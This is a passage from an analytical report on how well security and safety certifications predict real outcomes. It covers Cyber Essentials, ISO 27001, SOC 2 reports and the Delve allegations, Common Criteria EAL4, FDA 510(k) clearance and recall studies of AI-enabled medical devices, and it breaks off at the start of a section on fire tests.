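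The differences in its 2025 results are much smaller than 92 percent. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that firms that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* reports that firms with login checks designed to resist phishing were 9 percent less likely to be breached than those with ordinary multi-factor login. If five controls each reduced breaches by 9 to 13 percent, and their effects multiplied, together they would reduce breaches by 38 to 50 percent. To reach 92 percent, each would have to reduce breaches by about 40 percent.

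But these figures may understate what basic controls do. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) notes that firms now differ in how well they use their controls, not in whether they have them, so a firm starting with none could gain more. In an earlier study, Marsh McLennan (2023) found that organisations which automatically applied secure settings were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, and secure settings are one of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The large difference between the two studies is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

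Insurers also choose their customers, often by asking about these same controls. An insurer might accept a firm with weak login security only if the rest of its security is unusually good. Insured firms with weak logins would then be safer than typical firms with weak logins, so strong logins would seem to matter less than they do. A researcher comparing claims can't correct for this without knowing which firms the insurer turned away. Marsh's data also show only correlations, so firms that rehearse for attacks may be safer simply because they are better run.

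### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, reviewed earlier research and found only a few studies of the standard's outcomes, which looked at share prices and financial performance rather than breaches. There should be good evidence about whether certification prevents breaches, because a certificate typically takes 6 to 18 months to get and can cost more than €50,000.

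Studies of certification's financial effects have had mixed results. Studies of 32 and 25 certified firms found no benefit to share prices, while a study of 111 announcements found that prices rose. A study of 143 US-listed firms linked certification to higher profits and productivity. The work most relevant to security is from 2025, when Garg and colleagues examined whether certification makes a firm's shares less likely to crash after a breach. None of these studies shows whether certified firms have fewer breaches. A rise in share price shows that investors trust the certificate, but their trust could be misplaced.

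A white paper from the certification company PECB points out that none of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 were at ISO 27001-certified companies. This is weak evidence that certification prevents breaches, because few companies held the certificate. If one large company in a hundred was certified, and certification made no difference, a list of twenty breached companies would still have an 82 percent chance of containing no certified ones.

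An ISO 27001 certificate can cover anything from a single office to a whole corporation. An organisation can also hold one without having all the basic controls. Pye Tait surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

### How large is the effect?

The evidence doesn't establish how much less often organisations certified to ISO 27001 are breached, though a buyer may reasonably guess that a firm willing to spend a year on certification takes security more seriously than most.

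The evidence suggests that broad compliance programmes like the one at US hospitals temporarily reduce attacks from outside but do not reduce deliberate breaches by staff. Because Kwon and Johnson accounted for existing differences between hospitals, their study is also the best evidence that taking part in such a scheme can improve security, rather than just identify organisations that were already secure.

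The evidence that certified organisations are breached less often is strongest for schemes like Cyber Essentials, which check a few specific controls against common attacks on small firms. Certified firms probably have fewer incidents, but a 92 percent reduction is likely to be too high. A reduction of a third to a half would fit Marsh's 2025 figures, although this is a guess, and part of the reduction would come from careful firms choosing to apply. If an uncertified supplier has a 5 percent chance of a breach each year and a certified one has a 3 percent chance, a company with 40 certified suppliers still has about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them is breached within a year, assuming the breaches are independent.

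## What do buyers think SOC 2 reports and Common Criteria levels mean?

A US company that wants to check a supplier's security will often ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. In it, an accountant gives an opinion on the controls that a service company, such as a cloud host or payroll processor, uses to protect its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for these reports. A company buying a firewall or an operating system might look for a Common Criteria level instead.

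Both documents state their limits fairly openly, but a buyer has to read past the first page to find them. Researchers have tested how shoppers respond to seals on websites, but almost nobody seems to have tested what professional buyers believe these documents mean.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The vendor's managers write a description of the system they want examined and sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. A control is anything the vendor does to reduce a risk, such as closing a former employee's account. An accountant then examines the controls and gives an opinion.

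The accountant compares the controls with the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The vendor decides which of the five categories in that title the report will cover. According to KPMG, the AICPA is about to update the criteria, partly to deal with AI.

A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually several months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked. It also lists the auditor's tests and results. If a control failed some of the tests, the auditor records an exception. Carbone points out in *SOC 2 Report Explained* that minor exceptions are common even in reports with a clean opinion, where the auditor didn't consider them serious enough to change the conclusion.

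Many vendors rely on subcontractors. The AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that a vendor can include a subcontractor's controls in its description or carve them out. If they are carved out, the auditor doesn't examine them. The vendor may also have designed its controls assuming that customers will do certain things themselves.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a Type 1 report with the usual limits. *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR runs evaluations, but not its developers' sandboxes. The auditor did not examine Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. The auditor concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed on 1 August 2025, provided that they worked and that Amazon applied the controls expected of it. By the time the auditor signed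 this opinion in December, METR had changed its main internal service, which the report discloses.

An invented report shows how a clean opinion can miss the service that a buyer wants. Suppose the maker of the hospital's door locks now sells two online services. DoorWatch displays battery levels and alarms, and KeyPass sends digital keys to employees' phones. The hospital wants KeyPass. It asks for a SOC 2 report, and the maker sends this one:

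| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| System described | DoorWatch |
| Category | Security |
| Type and period | Type 2, 1 January to 30 June |
| Subcontractors carved out | The hosting company and the firm that runs customer logins |
| Controls left to customers | Closing the accounts of departing staff within a day |
| Exceptions | 2 of 25 former employees of the maker kept their access for over a week |
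| Auditor's opinion | Clean |

The auditor did not look at KeyPass. Even a hospital buying DoorWatch would have no assurance about the login page, because another firm runs it. The hospital's manager could see the name DoorWatch on the cover and assume that both services share the same systems, which might be true. Deloitte (2025) advises customers to confirm that the report covers the services, locations and system components they use, and to ask the vendor if they aren't sure.

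### Four misreadings of SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion about one company's system. It is easy to mistake for a certification, especially because some software companies advertise "SOC certification". In an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stressed that "SOC 2 is not a certification". She objected to badges because two companies could display the same one after very different examinations.

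A buyer who treats a SOC 2 report as a badge may never open it. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes a client whose software supplier claimed to have a SOC 2 report. The document contained a description, a list of controls and the managers' assertion, but no auditor's opinion. The supplier had put it together itself, and the client found out only when it read the document with Linford & Co. As an accounting firm, Linford & Co may have an interest in giving this warning, since only licensed accountants can sign these opinions. Accountants also add to the confusion by using terms inconsistently. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* notes that accountants never use the term "compliance" in SOC 2 examinations, yet Linford & Co uses it in the title of its guide.

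The auditor also assesses whether a vendor's controls are good enough to meet the vendor's own commitments to its customers, so a clean opinion doesn't mean that the vendor met a fixed standard. METR gives itself three days to remove a departing employee's access, and another organisation might choose a different limit. The AICPA supplies "points of focus" for each criterion, but doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the vendor addressed every one. The availability category sets no minimum level of performance, so a vendor that promises to restore service within four hours and one that promises five days could both get a clean opinion. There are still some minimum requirements, because the auditor usually has to address all the criteria in each category the vendor chooses, and a vendor that let anyone log in to its servers should not get a clean opinion on security.

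A SOC 2 opinion rarely covers the whole company. AICPA guidance describes a SOC 2 examination as generally covering the system or systems that provide a service. A buyer worried about the company as a whole could ask for a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which generally covers an organisation's entire programme for managing cyber risk.

A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a vendor's controls, not a measurement of how secure the vendor turned out to be. METR, for example, commits to regular penetration tests. In a Type 2 examination, an auditor would normally check that those tests took place, not try to break in. Even if every control worked as described, a thief could still get in by a route that none of them blocked. METR's auditor warned that people can make mistakes or get round the controls, and that controls can become inadequate as conditions change.

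Pawlicki said that SOC 2 provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The level of assurance refers to how much evidence the auditor needs before signing, not to how much the vendor promised. A buyer can therefore have strong evidence that a vendor keeps its promises even when those promises are very modest.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Common Criteria levels can also lead buyers to confuse strong evidence with strong claims. In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned EAL4, the fourth of seven levels. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reports that Microsoft promoted the result heavily.

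Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that the result meant much less than it appeared to. He objected first to the protection profile behind the evaluation, which assumed friendly users and required protection against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It was not meant for systems that face determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro's plain-language translation, quoted in METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, began "Don't hook this to the internet, don't run email". He added that customers shouldn't install software unless they completely trusted its developer, and that a hostile employee would defeat the protections.

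Businesses bought Windows 2000 to do most of those things. The profile described the environment as having "a moderate level of risk", which a buyer could easily take to mean an ordinary office with an internet connection. In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called the word "moderate" very unfortunate. He thought the people behind Common Criteria were exaggerating the levels slightly because they worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult.

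A higher level would not have fixed this because, as Shapiro and another participant in the discussion pointed out, the level governs only how rigorously the evaluators check the product. If a laboratory had evaluated Windows 2000 at EAL7 against the same profile, the evaluators would have examined the same security functions far more closely and with a more skilled attacker in mind. But the profile would still have assumed friendly users, and Microsoft would not have had to add any protections.

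Shapiro also objected that an EAL4 rating reflects paperwork about how the developers worked and shows "absolutely nothing about the quality of the software itself". This goes too far, because evaluators at that level also test the product, and Janovsky and colleagues' data gave some sign that stricter evaluations help. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) accepted the general idea but complained that people kept citing Shapiro's essay as if it had completely discredited Common Criteria. He also noted that profiles were optional, so a buyer has to read the security target to learn what the maker claimed.

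In the same mailing-list discussion, Shapiro described EAL4 as "nowhere near good enough for serious commercial use today". Adam Shostack, another participant, answered that people did consider such systems good enough for serious deployment. Shapiro agreed that businesses thought so, but said they were wrong because attackers routinely broke into these systems. Businesses' willingness to use Windows 2000 is poor evidence of whether EAL4 misled them, because it had been on sale for more than two years before it got the certificate and they had many other reasons to buy it.

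### How shoppers respond to seals

Experiments can isolate a seal's effect on shoppers because the experimenter decides who sees it. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (2013) analysed 9,098 shopping sessions at one online retailer. A large seal provider ran the experiment and assigned the seal at random. Shoppers who saw it were more likely to complete a purchase.

The retailer was equally trustworthy whether or not a shopper saw the seal. Still, someone who has never heard of a shop can reasonably take comfort from a seal if good shops are more likely than bad ones to have it, though they were no more likely to have TRUSTe's privacy seal.

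Özpolat and Jank (2015), in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, analysed more than a quarter of a million transactions at 493 online retailers, again from randomised experiments by a large seal provider. Seals had more effect at small retailers and on new shoppers. Shoppers have the least other information in these cases, so it makes sense for them to rely more on a seal, but they may also be the least able to tell whether they should. More than two seals could make a purchase less likely, perhaps because shoppers wondered why a shop needed so many.

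Seal providers supplied the data for both studies, and they profit if seals work. Random assignment makes it hard to bias the results of an experiment, but a company can still choose which experiments to share with researchers.

According to *Security Education against Phishing* (Kirlappos and Sasse, 2012), shoppers who see a tempting offer pay little attention to security warnings and instead look for signs that the site is trustworthy. If that's right, people often look at a seal when they already want to buy and would like a reason to go ahead. This helps scammers, who can copy a logo from another website in seconds.

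### The evidence on professional buyers is thin

A purchasing manager choosing a payroll provider has more time than a shopper, can read the whole report, and may have security staff to ask, but she may also be under pressure to finish quickly. It would be unwise to assume either that she responds to a SOC 2 report the way shoppers respond to a seal or that she responds differently.

The limited evidence comes mostly from accountants' anecdotes, which conflict. Linford & Co's client apparently accepted a report without noticing that it had no auditor. But Jeff Cook, an accountant at an IT audit firm, told the Journal of Accountancy that a report is worthless if a business partner rejects it, and the article suggests that savvy partners spot cookie-cutter reports. Both firms sell SOC 2 examinations, so they benefit when buyers worry about cheap ones.

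A buyer can demand a SOC 2 report while knowing how little it covers, so the popularity of these reports doesn't show what buyers think they mean. Researchers could learn more by giving several hundred purchasing staff the same file on an invented vendor, changing only the SOC 2 report. Half would get a report that covers the service on offer, and the rest would get one that covers a different service. If both groups were equally confident in the vendor and equally willing to skip their own checks, the staff were probably not reading the report's scope.

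### The allegations against Delve

Reading a SOC 2 report carefully is not much use if nobody carried out the tests it describes. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) made allegations in *Delve* about the start-up of that name, whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. DeepDelver alleged that the company produced fake evidence, generated auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped them, and told clients they were fully compliant when it had skipped major requirements. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the start-up was valued at $300 million, and several clients announced that they were moving to its rivals.

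Delve denied the allegations. Its founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign", and one founder, Karun Kaushik, said the posts mixed "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Delve attributed the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. It also argued that it was a software platform, not an auditor. It said "We have never signed an audit report", according to a timeline by Infinity Compliance, and compared itself to tax preparation software.

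In early April, Delve parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Observatorio Global, summarising a TechCrunch article, says that Delve promised to remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer clients free re-audits, and that Kaushik admitted the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. In these statements, Delve comes close to conceding that some of the audits were poor, but does not admit that anybody fabricated evidence.

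The AICPA has not announced a finding either. It says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name, and that it will act against members who broke professional standards. In May, the US law firm Jackson Lewis still described the claims as allegations in its article *The Delve Scandal* (2026).

Delve's point about templates has some merit, because all SOC 2 auditors work from the same criteria and much of their wording is standard. METR's report refers to "the period August 1, 2025", which looks like a phrase left over from a Type 2 template and is no reason to doubt the examination. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests at companies with different systems would be much harder to explain. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a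 May 2026 alert to the accountants who review other firms' work. If they suspect a problem, they may select several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five, and compare them. A buyer usually has only one report from each vendor, so can't easily make that comparison.

The comparison with tax software is fair if an independent accountant examined each client. It isn't fair if Delve wrote the conclusions, as the anonymous writer alleges, no matter who signed them. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns auditors more generally about contracts that shift professional judgement or access to evidence from them to a software provider.

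### Why a buyer who knows the limits might still ask for a report

A SOC 2 report can be a cheap first filter. Suppose a company has 40 possible vendors, half of them secure, and a proper security review costs $8,000 per vendor. If requiring a clean report works as well as the test that passes 95 percent of secure vendors and fails 70 percent of insecure ones, 19 secure vendors and 6 insecure ones will have a report. The company reviews 25 vendors instead of 40 and saves $120,000, but loses one secure vendor. With the weaker test, which fails only 25 percent of insecure vendors, it reviews 34 and saves $48,000. The company avoids false assurance in both cases because it doesn't treat the report as a substitute for its own review.

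Nobody has measured how well SOC 2 reports separate secure vendors from insecure ones, so how much buyers save by using the reports as a filter is unknown. The filter stops being useful if insecure vendors can buy a clean report as easily as secure ones. It may also exclude small vendors that have good security but can't afford an examination. Companies that sell SOC 2 software argue that they make reports more accessible to these vendors.

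A report can also give the buyer something to enforce, because the vendor's managers have put their controls in writing and signed an assertion about them. The buyer's contract can require a new Type 2 report every year and prompt notice of exceptions, and let the buyer leave if the auditor withholds a clean opinion. These terms can be worth having even if the buyer expects little from the audit itself. But they don't protect the buyer completely, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may face liability themselves. And if the hospital's contract requires only "a current SOC 2 report", the lock maker can send the one on DoorWatch every year and never have KeyPass audited.

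## Does FDA 510(k) clearance show that a medical device is safe?

Before a company can sell most medical devices in the US, it needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually 510(k) clearance. The FDA grants this clearance when it finds that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. It doesn't certify that the device met a safety standard, so clearance isn't strictly a certificate. Clearance is evidence that the new device is about as safe as the older one. Whether the new device is safe depends on how safe the older one was, and the FDA may never have assessed that directly.

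### Device classes and routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers devices such as bandages and toothbrushes, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps, and Class III covers the riskiest, such as artificial heart valves.

Most Class III devices need premarket approval. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* calls this the most rigorous route, because the maker has to demonstrate that the device itself is safe and effective. To show that it is safe, the maker needs valid scientific evidence that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Most Class II devices need only 510(k) clearance, which is based on a comparison with an earlier device, known as the predicate. A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can use a separate route called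 De Novo.

Approval has weaknesses too, since the FDA often approves a device on condition that the maker studies it further. Dhruva, Kesselheim and Redberg (2024), in *How Much Do Physicians Really Know About FDA Drug and Device Regulation*, report that makers of the highest-risk devices had completed and published only a third of these studies eight to ten years after approval. But according to *Beyond the 510(k)*, about 99 percent of the more than 155,000 devices the FDA has approved or cleared since 1976 went through 510(k) clearance instead of approval.

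The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that until 1976, the FDA generally did not review medical devices before they went on sale. A law passed that year gave the FDA the huge task of classifying every device on the market. Congress meant 510(k) as a temporary way to let new devices onto the market while the FDA did this.

### A chain of predicates

A device can serve as a predicate even if it got its own clearance by comparison with a still older one. Here is an invented family of tubes for draining fluid after surgery:

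| Year | Model | Change from the previous model | Evidence in the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1976 | A | | None, because it was already on sale |
| 1984 | B | Silicone instead of rubber | Tests of strength and skin irritation |
| 1995 | C | Narrower, with more holes | Flow tests |
| 2007 | D | Slippery coating | Tests of how the coating wears |
| 2021 | E | Sensor that warns nurses of a blockage | Electrical and software tests |

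Even if every comparison in the table is honest and sensible, model E reaches patients without anyone having run a clinical study of it or any of its predecessors. Since 1990, the FDA has been able to demand clinical evidence when it needs it to judge a change in technology, so it could have stopped the chain at any point. But the FDA notes in its advice on clinical studies that only a small percentage of 510(k) applications require clinical data.

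Small differences can also add up. Suppose model A causes infections in 2 percent of patients, and each new model raises the previous model's rate by a tenth, too little for a laboratory test to detect. Model E would have a rate of 2.9 percent. After eight new models the rate would be 4.3 percent, more than twice the original, although each model was nearly as safe as the one before. New models can also be better than old ones, and the same tests might miss that too.

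Real devices form chains like this. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes research that traced surgical meshes back through a network of equivalence claims. In a random sample of 1,000 cleared devices, only 17.5 percent had any published research. Manufacturers may have unpublished evidence, but doctors can't read it.

The same review reports that 4.3 percent of cleared devices had a predicate with an ongoing recall. Clearing such a device isn't always a mistake, because the recall might concern one badly made batch and not the design. However, devices whose predicates had been recalled were more likely to be recalled themselves, which suggests that some faults carry over from predicates to later devices.

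### The Institute of Medicine's finding

In 2009, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, whether the 510(k) process protected patients as well as it could. Two years later, the institute's committee concluded that, with some exceptions, the process was not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness. It added that the process could not be changed to do so as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device.

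Every chain of 510(k) clearances goes back to devices that were on sale before 1976. Expert panels sorted types of device into risk classes, but neither they nor the FDA assessed whether individual devices were safe and effective in patients. Finding a new device equivalent to its predicate doesn't provide safety evidence that the predicate lacked. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of clearance in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. More careful reviews wouldn't solve the problem, because comparing a new device with an untested one, however accurately, doesn't test the new device.

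The Institute of Medicine also reported that about 15 percent of the Class II and III applications the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and that the FDA found 99.5 percent of those devices substantially equivalent. This rate may make the FDA look more lenient than it was, because makers may have avoided applying with devices they expected to fail, or withdrawn them before a decision.

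The committee found that the available information couldn't support confident conclusions about whether cleared devices were safe or unsafe. It couldn't read complete applications, because the law protects makers' confidential information. The committee did not believe there was a public-health crisis and wasn't suggesting that any cleared device was unsafe. It accepted that decades of use in hospitals gave some confidence in the older devices. Its evidence therefore shows that 510(k) is an immature test of safety, but doesn't show that the test gives bad results.

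It recommended that the FDA collect the information needed to design a replacement, and that Congress then pass a law to create it.

### The reply from the FDA and industry

The FDA agrees that the 510(k) standard is comparative, but argues that safety and effectiveness underlie every decision. Its reviewers examine performance data, which may include laboratory tests and, where appropriate, clinical studies. The average application has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The FDA has also barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 84 percent of them since 2012. It reports that fewer than 2 percent of 510(k) devices a year are recalled in either of the two more serious categories.

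Supporters of the process made a similar argument to the Institute of Medicine, saying that there had been few recalls of the most serious kind. Industry representatives also told the committee they were concerned about how often the FDA was asking for clinical data, a concern companies wouldn't have if the review were a formality.

Some of these points are stronger than others. The length of an application measures effort, as do the records of coding practices that Rushby criticised in software certification. The barred predicates are only about 1 percent of the devices authorised since 1976, although they show that the FDA acts on evidence of problems. An annual recall rate can make the long-term risk of recall seem lower than it is. If 2 percent of devices had a recall each year, and every device ran the same risk, about 18 percent would have at least one recall in ten years.

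The FDA's best argument is that most 510(k) devices use technologies with a long record of use without safety concerns. If doctors have put silicone drains in millions of patients and would have noticed an unusual number of infections, then showing that a new drain closely resembles the old ones is real evidence of safety. But the strength of that evidence depends on how much is known about the older device, called the predicate. The two sides disagree on this point, because the Institute of Medicine found the data on devices in use too poor to reveal how much harm they did. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that as few as 3 percent of adverse events may reach the FDA, so the absence of reported safety concerns is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

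### What has changed since 2011

Clearance still depends on substantial equivalence. In 2018, the FDA discussed retiring older predicates, but it moved away from the idea after considering public comments, according to MedTech Dive. In September 2023, the FDA published three draft guidance documents, which cover choosing a predicate, when an application may need clinical data, and evidence for implants. The first, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), was still marked as a draft and "not for implementation" in March 2026. Even a final version would only be a recommendation.

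Some makers can also have an outside organisation accredited by the FDA review their application. These makers might look for a more lenient reviewer, which they couldn't do if the FDA handled all reviews itself. In September 2026, GAO's *Medical Devices*, a report from the audit office of the US Congress, called on the FDA to strengthen its policies for auditing these organisations.

RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* reports that the FDA's next agreement on device makers' fees will focus on making reviews more consistent instead of faster. Consistency would help makers predict what the FDA wants, but it wouldn't make the 510(k) comparison with an existing device a more valid test of safety.

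### What people take clearance to mean

Under an FDA rule, 21 CFR 807.97, clearance does not denote official approval of a device. A maker that uses clearance to imply approval is misbranding its product, which is illegal. It can advertise the device as "FDA cleared" but not as "FDA approved".

Even specialists blur the distinction between clearance and approval. Nearly all AI-enabled devices went through 510(k), according to one recent study, but they are repeatedly described as "approved" in another. A patient who sees either term on a website could understandably think they mean the same thing.

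Surveys suggest that people expect a lot from the FDA, though most of the questions were not about clearance. A 2017 survey of 1,744 US adults asked about prescription drugs, which face a much stricter review than most devices. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals*, reports that only 25.1 percent of respondents understood that an approved drug won't necessarily help most people who use it. The survey also found that 17.5 percent thought an approved drug would cure the condition it was prescribed for, and 42.9 percent could not accurately report that approved drugs may cause harm. But more than half understood that the FDA approves drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks.

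In the poll in STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Americans' Attitudes About Changing Current Prescription Drug & Medical Device Regulation* (2016), 49 percent of adults thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of regulating the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, compared with 41 percent for drugs. Most devices need less evidence than drugs do, so this result is odd if people were judging the evidence. But the question gave pacemakers, joint replacements and breathing equipment as examples, so many people were probably thinking of the riskiest devices.

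Many physicians admit that they don't understand device approval well. In a survey of 509 US internists, cardiologists and oncologists, described by UCSF Health, only 17 percent reported a moderate or better understanding of how the FDA approves devices. The lead author told OncLive that 39 percent understood it "not at all well". Yet 76 percent said that FDA approval influenced their decision to use a new drug or device "a lot", and 60 percent thought the FDA should require at least two randomised trials for most new devices, though a cleared device may have had none.

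These results are worrying, but they don't measure false assurance from clearance. Most of the survey's device questions were about high-risk devices, which usually need full approval instead of clearance. A physician who doesn't know the details could also be right to rely heavily on the FDA if its decisions were good. The researchers did not ask physicians how likely they thought a cleared device was to harm a patient.

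Future clinicians may not understand device regulation much better than current ones. *Health Professional Students' Knowledge About FDA Drug and Medical Device Regulation* (Sangha, Redberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 175 final-year medical, pharmacy and nurse practitioner students at one California university. Only 14 percent reported any teaching about device approvals, compared with 71 percent for drug approvals.

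### Two studies of AI-enabled devices

AI-enabled devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, are useful for checking whether missing evidence matters, because there are many of them and many reached the market without a published clinical study. Healthcare Brew (2025) counted 1,247 on the FDA's list that August. If clinical testing catches faults that a comparison with a predicate misses, we would expect makers to recall the untested devices more often.

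Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, both looked for this pattern:

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
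| Group compared with devices that had reported evidence | No reported clinical validation | Information on clinical studies missing |
| Result | Odds ratio of 2.8 | Hazard ratio of 1.39 |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a recall in two groups. If makers recalled 4 percent of devices with reported validation, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that they recalled about 10 percent of those without it. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which recalls occur, so a ratio of 1.39 means that the recall rate is 39 percent higher at any given time.

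Lee and colleagues took each device's validation status from public FDA summaries, so some makers may have run tests that the summaries don't mention. The researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. The interval around their odds ratio is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

They also found that 43 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. The 43 percent is a share of 182 recall events, which involved 60 devices. Only about 3.4 percent of all the devices in the study had a recall in their first year. The comparison with other devices may be unfair because the number of AI-enabled devices has grown quickly, so many were too new to have had a late recall when the study ended.

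### Why the second study is weaker than its summary

Ren and colleagues conclude in their summary that missing information on clinical studies "was associated with a higher chance of recall", but their interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the result does not clearly confirm the earlier one. The data are compatible with devices in the missing-information group having a recall rate anywhere from 16 percent lower than devices with published studies to three and a half times as high.

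The researchers could still report an increased risk because they counted any factor with at least an 80 percent Bayesian probability of a hazard ratio above 1. A factor can meet this threshold even when there is a one-in-five chance that it doesn't raise the risk. The threshold may be sensible for deciding which devices to watch more closely, but it is low for concluding that clinical evidence prevents recalls.

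The result also concerns devices with missing information about clinical studies, rather than devices known to have had no study. Ren and colleagues placed 218 devices recorded as having no clinical performance study in a separate group, which is more relevant to concerns about untested devices. They did not list this group among the factors that met even their 80 percent rule. For a typical device with no reported problems, their model estimates the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 percent with a clinical study, 4.9 percent without one and 5.4 percent if the information is missing. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

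The gap looks much bigger before any adjustment. Companies recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a clinical study, 7.8 percent of those without one and 7.2 percent of those with missing information. Hardware may explain part of the difference, since devices that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, against 2.1 percent for software alone. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, but Lee and colleagues did not. If makers of scanners and other equipment report clinical studies less often than makers of software, some of the odds ratio of 2.8 could reflect faulty equipment rather than untested AI.

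On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model also controlled for problems reported after each device went on sale. If a lack of testing lets faults through, and those faults lead to recalls, controlling for the reported problems will hide part of the harm from not testing. Their statistical method also pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, to reduce chance findings among more than 30 factors.

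The 2026 study doesn't refute the 2025 one, but it adds little support. The two studies drew on nearly the same FDA list, so they would share many of the same chance patterns in the data even if their results had matched exactly. It's reasonable to suspect that devices without reported clinical evidence are riskier, and the FDA may soon ask for more evidence. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year.

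### Recalls as a measure of harm

A recall happens only if somebody notices a fault and the company or the FDA acts on it. A dangerous device will therefore have no recalls if nobody reports the fault, or if hospitals bought the device but never used it. A careful company may also recall a device over a fault that has hurt nobody, so a recalled device may have a less serious fault than one that a careless company left on the market.

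This could explain why publicly traded companies, which made 53 percent of the AI-enabled devices in Lee and colleagues' study, accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Public companies may also sell more of each device, so more users can find faults, and they may have more staff to follow up complaints. The recall figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out faults that companies fixed with a software update without calling it a recall.

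Faults in AI software may be especially hard to notice. Suppose a maker claims that its software finds 90 percent of tumours, but in ordinary hospitals it finds only 80 percent. A hospital that scans 20 patients with tumours in a year would expect the software to miss two, but it misses four. A radiologist who catches all four will probably attribute the two extra misses to chance, and one who relies on the software may take months to learn that there were any misses to report.

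## What happened when regulators relied on fire and body-armour tests that missed the danger?

A burning building or a bullet hole in a police vest is hard to ignore, whereas a radiologist might put two extra missed tumours down to chance. Fire and body-armour tests therefore show what regulators do once they learn that a test missed something. In the US, foam plastics and police vests passed tests that didn't match the conditions in which people used them. The cladding on Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, had a similar problem, but its manufacturer had also hidden a test result that revealed the danger.

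### Foam plastics

In the early 1970s, US manufacturers sold foam plastics with labels such as "self-extinguishing", based on small-scale flame tests. In such a test, a technician holds a flame to a small piece of foam, takes the flame away and watches whether the foam stops burning.

A small piece of burning foam on a laboratory bench loses heat to the cool air around it, whereas hot smoke and other burning surfaces keep heating foam on the walls and ceiling of a burning room. So the same foam can go out in the laboratory and burn fiercely in a house. Even if every laboratory got the same result, the test was not a valid guide to how foam would behave in a real fire.

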